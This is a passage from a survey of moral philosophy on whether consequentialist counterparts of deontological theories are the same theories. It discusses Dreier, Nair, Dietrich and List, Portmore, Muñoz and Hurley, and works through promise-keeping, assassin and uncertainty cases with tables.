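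A consequentialist copying Kamm's theory has to rank outcomes by how many violations they contain and who commits them. Baumann thinks this changes the explanation, because Kamm points to a fact about the person while the consequentialist points to a fact about the outcome. If Dreier were right, Kamm and the consequentialist wouldn't be disagreeing, which Baumann finds hard to believe.

In reply to a similar challenge from Portmore, Dreier says that calling a feature "good" matters no more than calling a difference in temperature a "degree". Baumann complains that this only repeats the Extensionality Thesis. A defender of Dreier could respond that if being inviolable just *is* being someone whom others may not violate, it can hardly explain why others may not violate that person. Kamm's explanation needs some further fact that gives people this status, such as their capacity to reason. A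 consequentialist could cite the same fact to explain why violations rank so low. Kamm and the consequentialist would then be like the two theorists in the mafia case, who start from the same fact about the victim and disagree only about whether a ranking comes between that fact and the verdict.

### Can the best outcome be the wrong one to choose?

Dreier's argument also requires that the notions of the best outcome and of what to choose always coincide. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair gives a reason to doubt this. He is replying to Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, who proved in 1991 that for any set of deontic verdicts, some ranking of outcomes yields those verdicts.

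Nair asks us to imagine an "anti-consequentialist" who thinks you have most reason to do whatever has the *worst* expected outcome. You can punch John in the face or leave him alone, and you obviously have more reason to leave him alone. The anti-consequentialist can get this result if leaving John alone has the worse outcome. The proof guarantees that such a ranking exists, but it doesn't rank the outcomes by how good they are, because we know that it is worse for John to get punched.

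Nair then argues that the same is true of some rankings consequentialists would need to copy constraints. Two people, A and B, have each hired three assassins. They are in separate rooms, and each can press a button. Which buttons they press determines how many of the assassins receive an email calling them off.

| | B doesn't press | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't press** | A: 1 murder, B: 1 murder | A: 3 murders, B: 0 murders |
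| **A presses** | A: 0 murders, B: 3 murders | A: 2 murders, B: 2 murders |

Whether or not B presses, if A presses, A commits one fewer murder and B commits two more. The common-sense constraint on murder therefore requires A to press, and it requires the same of B. If both press, four people die, instead of the two who would have died if neither had.

A consequentialist with one shared ranking can require both of them to press only by saying that pressing improves the outcome whatever the other person does. That puts the outcome with four murders at the top and the outcome with two at the bottom. But everyone, including A and B, ought to prefer one murder each to two murders each. Nair assumes that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better. If so, the consequentialist's ranking gives the right verdicts but isn't a ranking by goodness.

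A consequentialist who uses agent-relative rankings avoids this problem. Relative to A, the best outcome is the one in which A commits no murders, and "one murder each" and "two murders each" fall in the middle, with the first ranked higher. B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed. Nair doesn't count this as consequentialism, but Dreier does. Even so, the case shows that we can all agree that it would be better if neither pressed, while A and B each ought to press. Dreier might say that "better" is still tied to choice here, because someone who could pick between those two outcomes should pick the one with fewer murders, although neither A nor B has that choice.

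The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, using an example Frank Jackson published in 2014. A woman is free to raise either arm, both or neither.

| What she does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Raises both arms | Wonderful things |
| Raises only her right arm | OK things |
| Raises neither arm | OK things |
| Raises only her left arm | Dreadful things |

She also knows that if she raises her left arm, she won't raise her right, although she could, and dreadful things will happen. If she doesn't raise her left arm, things will be OK, so not raising it has the better outcome. But some theorists judge an act by the best option that includes it. The best option that includes raising her left arm is raising both arms, which would be wonderful, so on their view she ought to raise her left arm.

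Both sides can accept everything in the table. They agree about which outcomes are better but disagree about whether she ought to raise her left arm. This is hard to explain if "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" express the same notion.

Dreier could point out that these theorists give different verdicts, whereas he claims only that theories with the *same* verdicts are the same. The example therefore doesn't refute the Extensionality Thesis, but it does weaken his reason for believing it, which was that the two notions must always apply to the same cases.

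### Recording what matters and how it matters

If two theories with the same verdicts can differ, a rightness function can't represent the difference, because it records only which acts are permitted. To represent it, Dietrich and List propose a "reasons structure", which has two parts.

- The *normative relevance function*, N, says which properties matter in each choice.
- The *weighing relation*, written ⊵, says which sets of properties outweigh or tie with which others.

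To find out whether an option is permitted, we list the properties it has that matter, and compare that list with the list for each alternative. The option is permitted if its list outweighs or ties with all of them. In symbols, where K is the choice and N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in that choice,

R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available y}.

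We can now build two reasons structures that give the same verdicts. Suppose a utilitarian and a believer are organizing an outing. The utilitarian thinks that total pleasure matters, and that more of it outweighs less. The believer thinks that the only property that matters is accordance with God's will, and that having it outweighs not having it. She also thinks God always wills us to choose the option with the most pleasure. A concert would produce 10 units of pleasure, a picnic 7 and a lecture 3. They face two choices. All three options are available in the first, but the concert has sold out in the second.

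| Choice | Option | What matters to the utilitarian | What matters to the believer | Permitted by both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concert | Pleasure of 10 | Accords with God's will | Yes |
| 1 | Picnic | Pleasure of 7 | – | No |
| 1 | Lecture | Pleasure of 3 | – | No |
| 2 | Picnic | Pleasure of 7 | Accords with God's will | Yes |
| 2 | Lecture | Pleasure of 3 | – | No |

The utilitarian and the believer have the same rightness function, in this choice and in any other. But the picnic produces 7 units of pleasure whatever the alternatives are, while it accords with God's will only when there is no concert. Dietrich and List's definition of consequentialism excludes properties that depend on the context, so the utilitarian is a consequentialist and the believer isn't.

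The same theory can apparently have more than one reasons structure. Dietrich and List describe two for ethical egoism. In one, what matters varies with the agent, so Abe's welfare matters when Abe is choosing and Bert's matters when Bert is. In the other, the same thing matters in every choice, namely the agent's own welfare. Their definition makes the first structure consequentialist and the second non-consequentialist. Yet they present both as representations of the same theory, and it is hard to imagine two egoists disagreeing about which is correct.

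Dietrich and List also prove that for any reasons structure on which different things matter in different contexts, there is another that gives the same verdicts and on which the same things always matter. Suppose guests should take off their shoes in one country but not in another. We could say that shoes matter in the first country and not in the second, or that following the local custom matters everywhere. This might be a real disagreement about the basis of good manners, or just two ways of describing the same view. We can't tell which from the reasons structures, so we need another test.

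### What would change their minds?

One test of whether two people hold the same theory is whether the same discovery would change both their minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer who thinks that God wills us to maximize pleasure becomes convinced that God isn't good and wills us to torture children for fun. She would have to conclude that torturing children for fun is right. A plain utilitarian would change none of his verdicts, because he never thought they depended on God's will.

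The believer may even think God wills us to maximize pleasure because that produces the best outcome. The value of the outcome is then part of her explanation, as it is of the utilitarian's. But in her view it makes an act right only through God's will, so a discovery about God's will could still force her, but not the utilitarian, to change her mind about which acts are right.

What the believer would say in this test matters even if her theory is extensionally equivalent to utilitarianism, so that God couldn't have willed anything else, because people can come to believe impossible things. A student might easily think that 1,001 is prime, though it couldn't be, since it is 7 × 11 × 13. We can ask what else the student would then have to believe, and we can ask the same about the believer.

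The cooks are in a different position, because if one of them discovers that the water is boiling at a lower temperature than she thought, the other has to change his number too. Unless someone has made a mistake converting between the scales, nothing they could learn about the water would give only one of them a reason to revise.

Abe's deontologist and her consequentialist counterpart hold different theories. Suppose someone persuades them both that Abe has no more reason than a bystander to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer must now say that Abe should break it, since a bystander should prefer one broken promise to two. The deontologist can still say that he should keep it, because he gave his word.

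But suppose the consequentialist copied his ranking from the deontologist's verdicts, and by "ranks higher" he means only "is permitted when the other is forbidden". He then has no reason to change the ranking unless she changes a verdict, and when she does, he must change it too. He will agree with her whatever either of them learns. Dreier's description fits this pair very well.

Whether a consequentialist counterpart is a new theory seems to depend on what its author means by the ranking. If the ranking is meant as a claim that could be wrong even when the verdicts are right, the counterpart is a rival to the original theory; otherwise it is the same theory in different notation.

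### Rival explanations in science and ethics

Dietrich and List compare the equivalence of moral theories to a problem in the philosophy of science that they trace to W. V. Quine. Two scientific theories can fit all the same observations and still explain them differently. In Newton's physics, for example, no experiment could show whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed.

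Scientific realists think at most one of the physicists is right, even if we can never find out which. Instrumentalists think little is at stake, because the point of a theory is to fit the observations. In ethics, the verdicts correspond to the observations and the right-makers to the drift. Dietrich and List see Dreier's view as the counterpart of instrumentalism. They think anyone who wants to know how we ought to act and also *why* should side with the realist.

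Baumann takes the realist's side too. He argues that the main moral traditions give explanations that can't all be true, and notes that consequentialism and deontology, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, have often been defined in opposition to each other. He admits that consequentializers use "consequence" so broadly that a deontologist might wonder whether she has anything left to disagree with. That doubt is harder to raise about a classical utilitarian and a Kantian who agree on every case, because the utilitarian uses the word in its ordinary sense. Baumann regards his case against Dreier as provisional, since a full answer also depends on what moral words mean and how we come to know moral truths.

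If Baumann is right, someone could know what to do in every possible case without knowing what makes any of those actions right. Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts whatever anyone believes, would have to accept that some of those facts aren't reflected in any verdict. They could reply that verdicts aren't our only evidence. Many people are sure that the surgeon must not kill her patient, and nearly as sure that this is because of what she would be doing to *him*, whereas physicists have no comparable convictions about absolute drift.

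Another response is to be a realist only about verdicts, and to deny that there is any further fact about what makes acts right. Schroeder suggests that this might be Dreier's best support for the Extensionality Thesis. But it would be a drastic conclusion, since most moral philosophers think of themselves as looking for facts about what makes acts right. Schroeder also notes that Dreier doesn't argue for it.

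Earnest consequentializers can't accept that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, either. They hope to show that the consequentialist version of a theory is more plausible than the original, and Schroeder points out that this is possible only if the two are different theories. They also rely on the appeal of the idea that we may always do what is best. If "best" just meant "to be chosen", that idea would be true by definition, and deontologists could accept it without giving anything up.

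## Is the consequentialist version ever the better theory?

Earnest consequentializers think the consequentialist version of common-sense morality is the true account of why acts are right. The label comes from Sergio Tenenbaum, who wrote about the perils of their project in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. Utilitarianism has unacceptable verdicts, but something about it is compelling, namely its act-consequentialism. Philosophers call this the Compelling Idea.
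2. Deontological theories have better verdicts but give up the Compelling Idea.
3. A consequentialist counterpart keeps the Compelling Idea and most or all of the better verdicts, and it loses nothing nearly as compelling.
4. So the counterpart is more attractive than either utilitarianism or the deontological theory.

The argument can succeed without exact extensional equivalence, because a consequentialist counterpart that departs from common sense in a few cases might still be the best theory overall. But it needs a compelling idea that only consequentialists can hold. If Abe's deontologist can hold it too, she gains nothing by changing her theory.

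### What is the Compelling Idea?

Perhaps the idea is that you may always do what is best. This is hard to deny, but the deontologist doesn't deny it, since she thinks the best thing Abe can do is keep his promise. Hurley argues that consequentialists confuse this with the claim that you may always bring about the best *outcome*. In *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review of Hurley's 2024 book, Cummiskey (2026) calls the two claims the Action Idea and the Outcome Idea. A Kantian might think an action is best because it respects someone, and an Aristotelian because it is what a good friend would do. Both can accept the Action Idea and reject the Outcome Idea.

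Only consequentialists accept the Outcome Idea, and anyone who believes in constraints already finds it implausible. If "best" means best from no particular standpoint, the consequentializer's theory conflicts with the idea too, because one broken promise is better than two and her theory forbids Abe to bring about that better outcome. She can keep the Outcome Idea only by adopting a ranking that everyone shares, like Dougherty's or Setiya's.

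Most consequentializers instead say that you may always bring about the outcome that is best *relative to you*. Mark Schroeder (not the S. Andrew Schroeder who wrote about Rawls and the two tax policies) objects in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) that we have no ordinary grasp of this notion. In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020), Schuessler considers what "good relative to Abe" could mean. It doesn't mean "good for Abe", as Azra's case showed. It can't mean "good in Abe's opinion" either, because then people who saw nothing wrong with lying would be free to lie.

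Defenders often reply that "good relative to" is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in a theory. That may be enough for someone who only wants a consequentialist model of deontology. But an earnest consequentializer needs an idea that people find appealing before they have a theory, and a term that gets its meaning from a theory doesn't provide one.

The consequentializer also can't go back to the simpler wording, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Mark Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, considers the view that "good" is an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking. On this view, when a bystander uses the simpler wording, "best" means best relative to her. The best outcome relative to her is the one with a single broken promise, so her statement implies that Abe may break his.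 The consequentializer's theory forbids him to, so it implies that her statement is false.

Monika Betzler and Jörg Schroth concluded in 2019 that only agent-neutral consequentialism can be compelling. That seems too strong because, as Muñoz points out, an egoist who thinks that all that matters is promoting his own interests may have a coherent and compelling view, even though his ranking is agent-relative.

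Portmore avoids talk of relative goodness by appealing to preference. On his proposal, you may always bring about the outcome you have most reason to want. We do understand this, because we often judge what someone should hope for, as in the case of Sergio and the two drowning groups. The proposal also explains what utilitarians and egoists have in common. Both think what you should do depends on what you should prefer, but they disagree about what you should prefer.

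Philippa Foot thought consequentialism appeals to people because of a similar idea, that if one state of affairs is better than another, nobody can rightly prefer the worse one. She tried to dispel this idea by arguing that we understand "the best outcome" only as the outcome that benevolence favours among those we can justly bring about. If she is right, the utilitarian cannot justify the surgeon's operation by appealing to the best outcome, since the operation has already been ruled out as unjust. But her argument is then also a problem for the consequentializer, who cannot use the best outcome to explain why the operation is unjust.

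Portmore's proposal escapes this problem because it doesn't mention the best outcome. It also suggests that Foot's thought was mistaken. It might be better overall for Sergio to rescue the larger group, but you should still want him to rescue your child.

Sachs points out that Portmore's proposal is also available to the deontologist, who only has to "accept the fruits of the consequentialist's labor." Suppose the consequentializer shows that Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. The deontologist can agree and add that he must keep it because he gave his word. Her theory then also permits everyone to bring about the outcome they have most reason to want.

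To exclude her, Portmore adds the explanatory claim that an act is right or wrong *because of* the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome to the alternatives. Sachs concedes that his argument doesn't work against a claim of this kind. The addition has some appeal because, as S. Andrew Schroeder (2010) explains in *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, once we have justified our judgments about value on such a view, we need almost no further argument to reach judgments about duty.

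Only consequentialists can now hold the idea, but it is much less obvious than "you may always do what is best". Someone who thinks that Abe must keep his promise because he gave his word will want an argument for it. The usual argument starts from the view that to act is to try to make the world go a certain way. If so, it seems natural that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting the world to go one way rather than another.

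### Is the ranking a gimmick?

Robert Nozick considered in 1974 whether a consequentialist could build constraints into her goal, and dismissed the attempt as gimmicky. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann compares this charge with one that philosophers of science make against André Kukla's recipe for constructing rival theories. The recipe turns any scientific theory into another on which the original is true while somebody is observing something, but the universe follows different laws when nobody is. The two theories fit all the same observations, yet no scientist would take the new one seriously.

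Baumann thinks consequentialist counterparts are more respectable than that, since they rely on familiar ideas about goodness and consequences. He takes more seriously the charge that they are parasitic, meaning they depend on the original theory for their explanations as well as their verdicts. Hurley complains that the ranking in such a theory can be an "explanatory fifth wheel." If we rank Abe's outcomes by looking up what the deontologist permits, the ranking can't explain why she is right.

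Portmore answers by arriving at the ranking differently, through what he calls the Coherentist Procedure. We hold fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher, meaning that the agent ought to prefer it. We then compare our judgments about what people ought to do with our judgments about what they ought to prefer. When these conflict, we revise one or the other until our beliefs as a whole are coherent.

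For example, suppose a deontological theory implies that turning your daughter in to the police is morally better than not turning her in, but it seems that you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. The Coherentist Procedure lets you revise either judgment, instead of automatically ranking the outcomes to suit the deontologist. You might conclude that you ought to prefer turning her in after all, or that turning her in isn't morally better. If you conclude the latter, your theory is no longer extensionally equivalent to the deontologist's.

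This answers the charge of gimmickry if we have judgments about preference that don't already depend on judgments about duty. In Abe's case, Portmore relies on Abe's special responsibility for his own promises, which he thinks is why Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs.

We can test this by taking away Abe's choice. Suppose he has lost his memory of last week and learns that either he broke a promise or Bert and Carl each broke a comparable one. If he should give priority to his own promises, he should hope that Bert and Carl broke theirs. Many people would hope for this, but it is less clear that they *ought* to. Someone who thinks Abe should hope for fewer broken promises can still think that he must keep his own when the choice is his.

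Schuessler offers a way to accept Abe's special responsibility without an agent-relative ranking. He thinks truthfulness is equally valuable whoever is being truthful, but that each person is accountable mainly for their own. If the only way to stop others from lying is to lie yourself, their lies don't count against you. On this account, special responsibility directly affects what Abe must do, without first giving him a reason to prefer that two other people break their promises. The earnest consequentializer therefore needs another reason to think that responsibility affects Abe's duty only by affecting what he has reason to prefer.

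E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a related objection long before the word "consequentializing" was in use. They argued that even if broken promises are bad, this is only because it is wrong to break a promise. Suppose Abe breaks a promise and nobody is disappointed. It is hard to say what is bad about the outcome without mentioning that he owed it to someone to keep his promise.

Portmore replies that Carritt and Ross have the explanation backwards, because reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes. He therefore can't explain the ranking of outcomes by the wrongness of the *act*. But he doesn't have to say that the badness of a broken promise is a brute fact, because he can still explain the ranking by a requirement on people's *attitudes*, such as a duty to respect others.

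### Are constraints about keeping your hands clean?

If Abe ought to keep his promise because he ought to prefer not to be a promise-breaker, he seems more concerned with himself than with the person he promised. Emet (2010) concludes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that we must choose between constraints and the view that all reasons for action rest on considerations of value. Christopher Howard (not the Howard who discussed Lois Lane) raises a similar objection with a case in which the mafia threatens to kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks you must refrain because of the sixth person's value, but that the consequentializer has to appeal to a "self-indulgent" preference for keeping your own hands clean.

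Portmore's fullest answer is a theory he calls Kantsequentialism, developed in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* (2023). Like the consequentialist in the earlier discussion of the mafia case, he argues from respect for the sixth person to a preference, and from that preference to the prohibition. He also explains how respect leads to the preference. On his account, we owe people respect because they can use reason to set and pursue their own ends. Respecting them includes aiming not to treat them as mere means, and generally giving this aim priority over other aims.

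Howard argues that if a reason has its source in the victim's value, it doesn't come from a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Portmore replies that this doesn't follow, since the victim's value could give you a reason to prefer an outcome, and that reason could give you a reason to act.

On Portmore's account, you treat someone as a mere means if you use them for some purpose without their free and informed consent, when they could reasonably refuse to give it. Suppose you give Juan a severe headache to spare several other people a mild one each. If Juan threatens nobody, he can reasonably refuse, because he has more to lose than any of the others has to gain. It seems he couldn't reasonably refuse if his headache would save several people's lives.

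Portmore uses a case based on one of Emet's to show that this theory doesn't require a preference for clean hands. You have given Valentino 2 cubic centimetres of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily 1 cubic centimetre each. One cubic centimetre is enough to kill, and any dose can be cancelled by an equal amount of antidote. You now obtain the only antidote there is, 2 cubic centimetres. You can save Valentino, so that you won't have murdered anyone, or save the other two, so that Yasmin won't have murdered anyone.

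Kantsequentialism can require you to save the other two instead of Valentino. You have already treated him as a mere means, and nothing you do now will change that, so all that remains is to prevent as many deaths as possible. Someone who cared most about clean hands would save Valentino.

The same distinction helps answer an objection from Frances Kamm. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and he can stop it only by shooting someone else and putting the body on top of it. If he should minimize the number of people he kills, he should shoot, which seems wrong. Portmore says the man has already treated the five as mere means by planting the bomb, so shooting a sixth person would only add to the number of people he has treated that way.

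These cases show that the consequentializer's agents needn't be preoccupied with their own moral records, but not that the victim's value explains the whole constraint. The sixth stranger is just as valuable as each of the five, and if you refuse to kill, the mafia will treat all five as mere means. To explain why you should give priority to how *you* treat people, Portmore appeals again to each person's greater responsibility for their own actions, an idea he takes from Bernard Williams. His explanation therefore includes a fact about the agent as well as one about the victim.

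He argues that this is sometimes an advantage. Suppose Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but can't keep all three promises. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two. But he shouldn't break it to help *David* keep promises to Bill and Frank. If the constraint depended only on what Joe owes Mark, the answer should be the same in both cases. Joe's responsibility for his own promises explains the difference. However, a deontologist could say that when Joe can keep only two of his three promises, his duties to Bill and Frank together outweigh his duty to Mark. David's promises give Joe no such duties.

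Kantsequentialism also departs from Kant. Kant thought that people have a worth beyond all price, so nothing could compensate for treating someone as a mere means. Portmore rejects this, and his theory permits a murder if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of murders by others or dozens by oneself. He regards this as an improvement, but a strict Kantian would say that the theory gives different verdicts from Kant's.

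### Muñoz's argument

Muñoz grants that the Compelling Idea might be compelling, but argues that consequentializers undermine its appeal. He traces that appeal to a view he calls Action as Production, on which performing an act just is aiming to produce some state of the world.

1. Consequentialism is compelling only if Action as Production is true.
2. If killing one person to save five is worse than letting one die to save five, then Action as Production is false.

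A consequentializer who copies the constraint against killing holds that killing is worse. If both premises are true, she has no reason to find consequentialism compelling.

Muñoz supports the first premise by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. A telic reason concerns an act's results, such as the fact that five people would die. A responsive reason concerns the situation the agent is already in, such as the fact that he made a promise or that someone has a right. If there are responsive reasons, it isn't puzzling that an act with the best outcome could still be wrong. To find the Compelling Idea compelling, we must think that only telic reasons count, and we would think so if acting were only a matter of producing outcomes.

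Muñoz compares action with belief. Suppose a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The offer might be a reason to get yourself hypnotized, but it isn't evidence that 2 + 2 = 5. Few people are attracted to the principle that you may believe anything if believing it would make things go best, because a belief is supposed to fit the facts. Muñoz argues that if the corresponding principle about action is more attractive, that must be because we think of action as production.

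To defend the second premise, he says that if killing is worse than letting die, something must make it worse. Given Action as Production, this could only be a difference in the acts' effects or in the acts themselves. The effects are the same, because one person dies and five live either way. But if an act is only an attempt to produce an outcome, he argues, two acts with the same effects are also intrinsically the same, so nothing could make killing worse.

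The consequentializer will likely say that killing has a different outcome from letting die because it produces the fact that someone has *killed*. Muñoz answers that this assumes what the consequentializer needs to show. The two produce different facts of this kind only if they are already different acts, and Action as Production doesn't explain why they are.

She might point instead to the physical differences. You have to move your arms to push a man off a footbridge, but not to let him fall. Muñoz replies with a supervillain who can make people disappear without moving. In one case, five people will disappear unless he makes a sixth disappear. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one. If he saves the five each time, the effects are the same, but most deontologists would say that he killed someone in the first case and let someone die in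 the second.

The two cases still differ in their pasts, since only five people were in danger in the first and all six were in the second. But Muñoz says that if that difference matters, it matters as a responsive reason. Abe's case has the same structure. When a broken promise has no bad effects, Abe's earlier act of promising distinguishes it from an innocent change of plan.

### What can a consequentializer answer?

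A natural reply is that two acts with the same effects can still have different aims. The villain aims at the sixth person's disappearance as a means of saving the others when he makes that person disappear, but not when he saves five out of six. Muñoz himself defines Action as Production in terms of what an act *aims* at producing, so the consequentializer can accept that view and still say these are different acts. Portmore's prohibition on treating people as mere means depends on this kind of difference.

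This reply works for some constraints but not all. Suppose you are driving five injured people to hospital, and you can only get there in time by running over a man who is trapped on the road. On a second drive, you pass a drowning man and don't stop. You have the same aim on both drives, and in each case one man dies and five people live. Most deontologists think it is wrong to run over the trapped man but not to pass the drowning man. The trapped man's death isn't a means to anything, so the consequentializer can't explain the difference by what you were trying to produce.

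Hurley rejects the view of action that Muñoz grants. Cummiskey explains that, in Hurley's view, the phrase "bring about" has two senses. Whenever Abe acts for a reason, he trivially brings it about that he acted for that reason. It is a much stronger claim that Abe always acts to promote some outcome, and that the outcome's value is what justifies his act.

The distinction is a problem for Portmore's argument from action. He says that every intentional act has an end, even if the end is only to perform the act, as when someone runs for the sake of running. This is plausible if it means only that Abe, in helping his friend, intends to help his friend. But it doesn't follow that Abe's reason for helping comes from the value of an outcome in which he has helped, since his reason might just be that he promised.

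Hurley traces the confusion to the standard theory of action, on which we justify an act by citing the agent's desire that something be the case. He argues that this theory leads to consequentialism, and he prefers accounts of action by G. E. M. Anscombe and Michael Thompson. Cummiskey notes that Hurley's argument also gives anyone who keeps the standard theory an argument for consequentialism, and he thinks Hurley assumes too quickly that consequentialism is unacceptable. But he finds Hurley's reply to the consequentializers convincing, even though he defends consequentialism himself.

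A consequentializer could also give up Action as Production and defend her theory in another way, such as by appealing to what Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, called the "air of paradox" around deontology. If broken promises are bad, it is puzzling that Abe is not allowed to act so that there are fewer of them. Portmore suggests that the puzzle disappears once we accept that if you ought to have certain ends, you ought to do whatever achieves them best. Abe must then have some end that he achieves by keeping his promise, such as not breaking promises himself. But a deontologist who believes in responsive reasons will reject Portmore's principle, because she thinks a promise can bind Abe whether or not keeping it achieves any of his ends.

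Portmore also argues that his theory is simpler than one with side-constraints, which are absolute limits on what people may do in pursuit of their ends. Suppose you break a trivial promise to save a life. You did the right thing but should still regret breaking the promise, which suggests that keeping promises was one of the ends you ought to have. If you can save someone without violating any constraint, you should, which suggests that you ought to pursue such ends. He thinks these two points explain all the plausible verdicts without side-constraints. A side-constraint theorist would need a long list of exceptions to explain why you may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so would save someone's limb or prevent a thousand other people from breaking similar promises.

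His last argument concerns cases in which there is no fact about whether an act would violate a constraint. Suppose Lupe was drunk at a party and said she would vote for a certain candidate, and it is a borderline case whether she was too drunk to make a genuine promise, so there is no fact about whether she promised. If there is an absolute constraint against breaking promises, there may be no fact about whether she is free to vote for someone else.

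Portmore can say that Lupe ought to aim to make sure she definitely hasn't broken a promise, and to weigh this aim against the good that a better candidate would do. The side-constraint theorist could limit the constraint to acts that would definitely break a promise. But then the constraint would give Lupe no reason to vote for the first candidate, and she seems to have some reason to.

These arguments count against absolute side-constraints, which many deontologists don't accept. Ross can say that the prima facie duty to save a limb outweighs the one to keep a promise, and that the overridden duty explains the regret. He could also say that Lupe's duty is weaker because it is uncertain whether she promised. Portmore (2023) explicitly takes no position on whether Ross's kind of theory is plausible. So even if Portmore's arguments succeed, they don't show that the consequentialist version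 is better than a moderate form of deontology.

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gives a more general reason to prefer a ranking of outcomes. He starts from an ideal agent, someone who is as good as possible at learning what the world is like and at satisfying their desires, and whose abilities don't depend on luck. Such a person can't depend on other people happening not to deceive or obstruct them. Smith concludes that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, and that they all want everyone to have the abilities of an agent and want that they themselves don't interfere when others use those abilities.

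Smith thinks that what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal counterparts would want us to do, and that we therefore have moral reasons to help people and not to interfere with them. An outcome has agent-relative value if your ideal counterpart would want it under a description that has to mention you, such as "I don't interfere with anyone". If this works, Smith can answer Mark Schroeder, because he has explained agent-relative value in terms of desires. But it isn't obvious why ideal agents must want not to interfere *themselves*, rather than want as little interference as possible, since nobody interferes in a world of ideal agents and both desires would be satisfied there.

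Smith also argues that we should understand these reasons in terms of valuable outcomes because we have to weigh them against one another. Helping sometimes matters more than not interfering and sometimes matters less, and he thinks we can make sense of this only by ranking outcomes by how much value they contain. He acknowledges that Kiesewetter's 2022 criticisms still need a response. Ross's theory also appears to be a counterexample, since he weighs a promise against a duty to help without first converting them into amounts of value.

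## Do equivalent theories stay equivalent under risk and moral uncertainty?

Weighing duties without numbers, as Ross does, becomes harder when nobody knows how an act will turn out. Suppose Abe has promised to meet Dina at noon. The bus will get him there an hour late. A shortcut over the hills gives him a 40% chance of arriving on time, but if it fails he won't arrive at all.

Suppose two theories both require Abe to maximize expected value, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Both rank arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above not arriving, so they agree whenever Abe knows what each act will lead to. But they assign different values to these outcomes.

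| | Doesn't arrive | Late | On time | Value of the bus | Expected value of the shortcut | Abe should take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | The bus |
| Second theory | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | The shortcut |

The shortcut is worth taking only if its chance of success is above 50% on the first scale, or above 20% on the second.

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls a theory merely ordinal if it ranks options but doesn't specify how far apart they are. A cardinal theory also fixes the ratios between the gaps. In the first theory, the step from late to on time is as big as the step from not arriving to late, while in the second it is four times as big. We can multiply a cardinal scale by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing those ratios. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in this way. Two consequentialist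 counterparts with the same ranking may also differ in the ratios, which makes Dreier's comparison with temperature less apt than it first seemed.

Whether Abe's choice counts against extensional equivalence depends on which verdicts we compare. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) distinguishes what someone objectively ought to do, given the facts, from what they subjectively ought to do, given their beliefs. Both theories imply that Abe objectively ought to take the shortcut if it would get him there on time, and the bus if it wouldn't. Brown's theorem covers only verdicts like these, because he assumes that each act leads to exactly one possible world.

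The theories give different verdicts about what Abe subjectively ought to do. If we count these as deontic verdicts, the theories were never extensionally equivalent, and we had compared them on too few cases. But many deontological theories contain no verdicts about gambles. A consequentialist counterpart to such a theory can't conflict with it about gambles, and the counterpart's verdicts about them are additions to the original theory.

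The ranking settles some choices between gambles without a scale. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. It therefore stochastically dominates the first, because for every level of value it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option. Two theories that rank all outcomes alike will agree about which options are dominated, since that depends only on the ranking and the probabilities. In Abe's case neither option dominates, because the bus is more likely to get him there at all and the shortcut is more likely to get him there on time.

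### Borrowing decision theory

Some philosophers consequentialize to get verdicts about gambles. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls his interest in consequentializing "purely instrumental". In work published in 2017, he starts with his deontological theory's verdicts in cases where the agent knows everything relevant. He builds a consequentialist theory that matches them, then applies decision theory to it to find out what his deontological theory requires when the agent knows less. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) also fit deontology into decision theory in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, but they concede that their model may misrepresent why the acts are right.

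However, many counterparts fit the verdicts under full information. On the theory described earlier, Abe's own broken promise is five times as bad as anyone else's. If *s* is the total badness of an outcome on that theory, a rival theory could measure badness by *s*² instead. Squaring never changes which of two totals is larger, so the two theories give the same verdicts whenever Abe knows what will happen.

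Now suppose that if Abe keeps his promise, there is a 50% chance that eight other people will break theirs and a 50% chance that nobody will. If he breaks his, nobody else will break one.

| | Abe breaks his promise | Abe keeps his promise | Abe should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness is *s* | 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | Keep it |
| Badness is *s*² | 25 | 0.5 × 64 = 32 | Break it |

These two consequentialist counterparts of the deontologist's theory differ on whether Abe may break his promise, so she can't consult one to find out until she has said how much worse some outcomes are than others.

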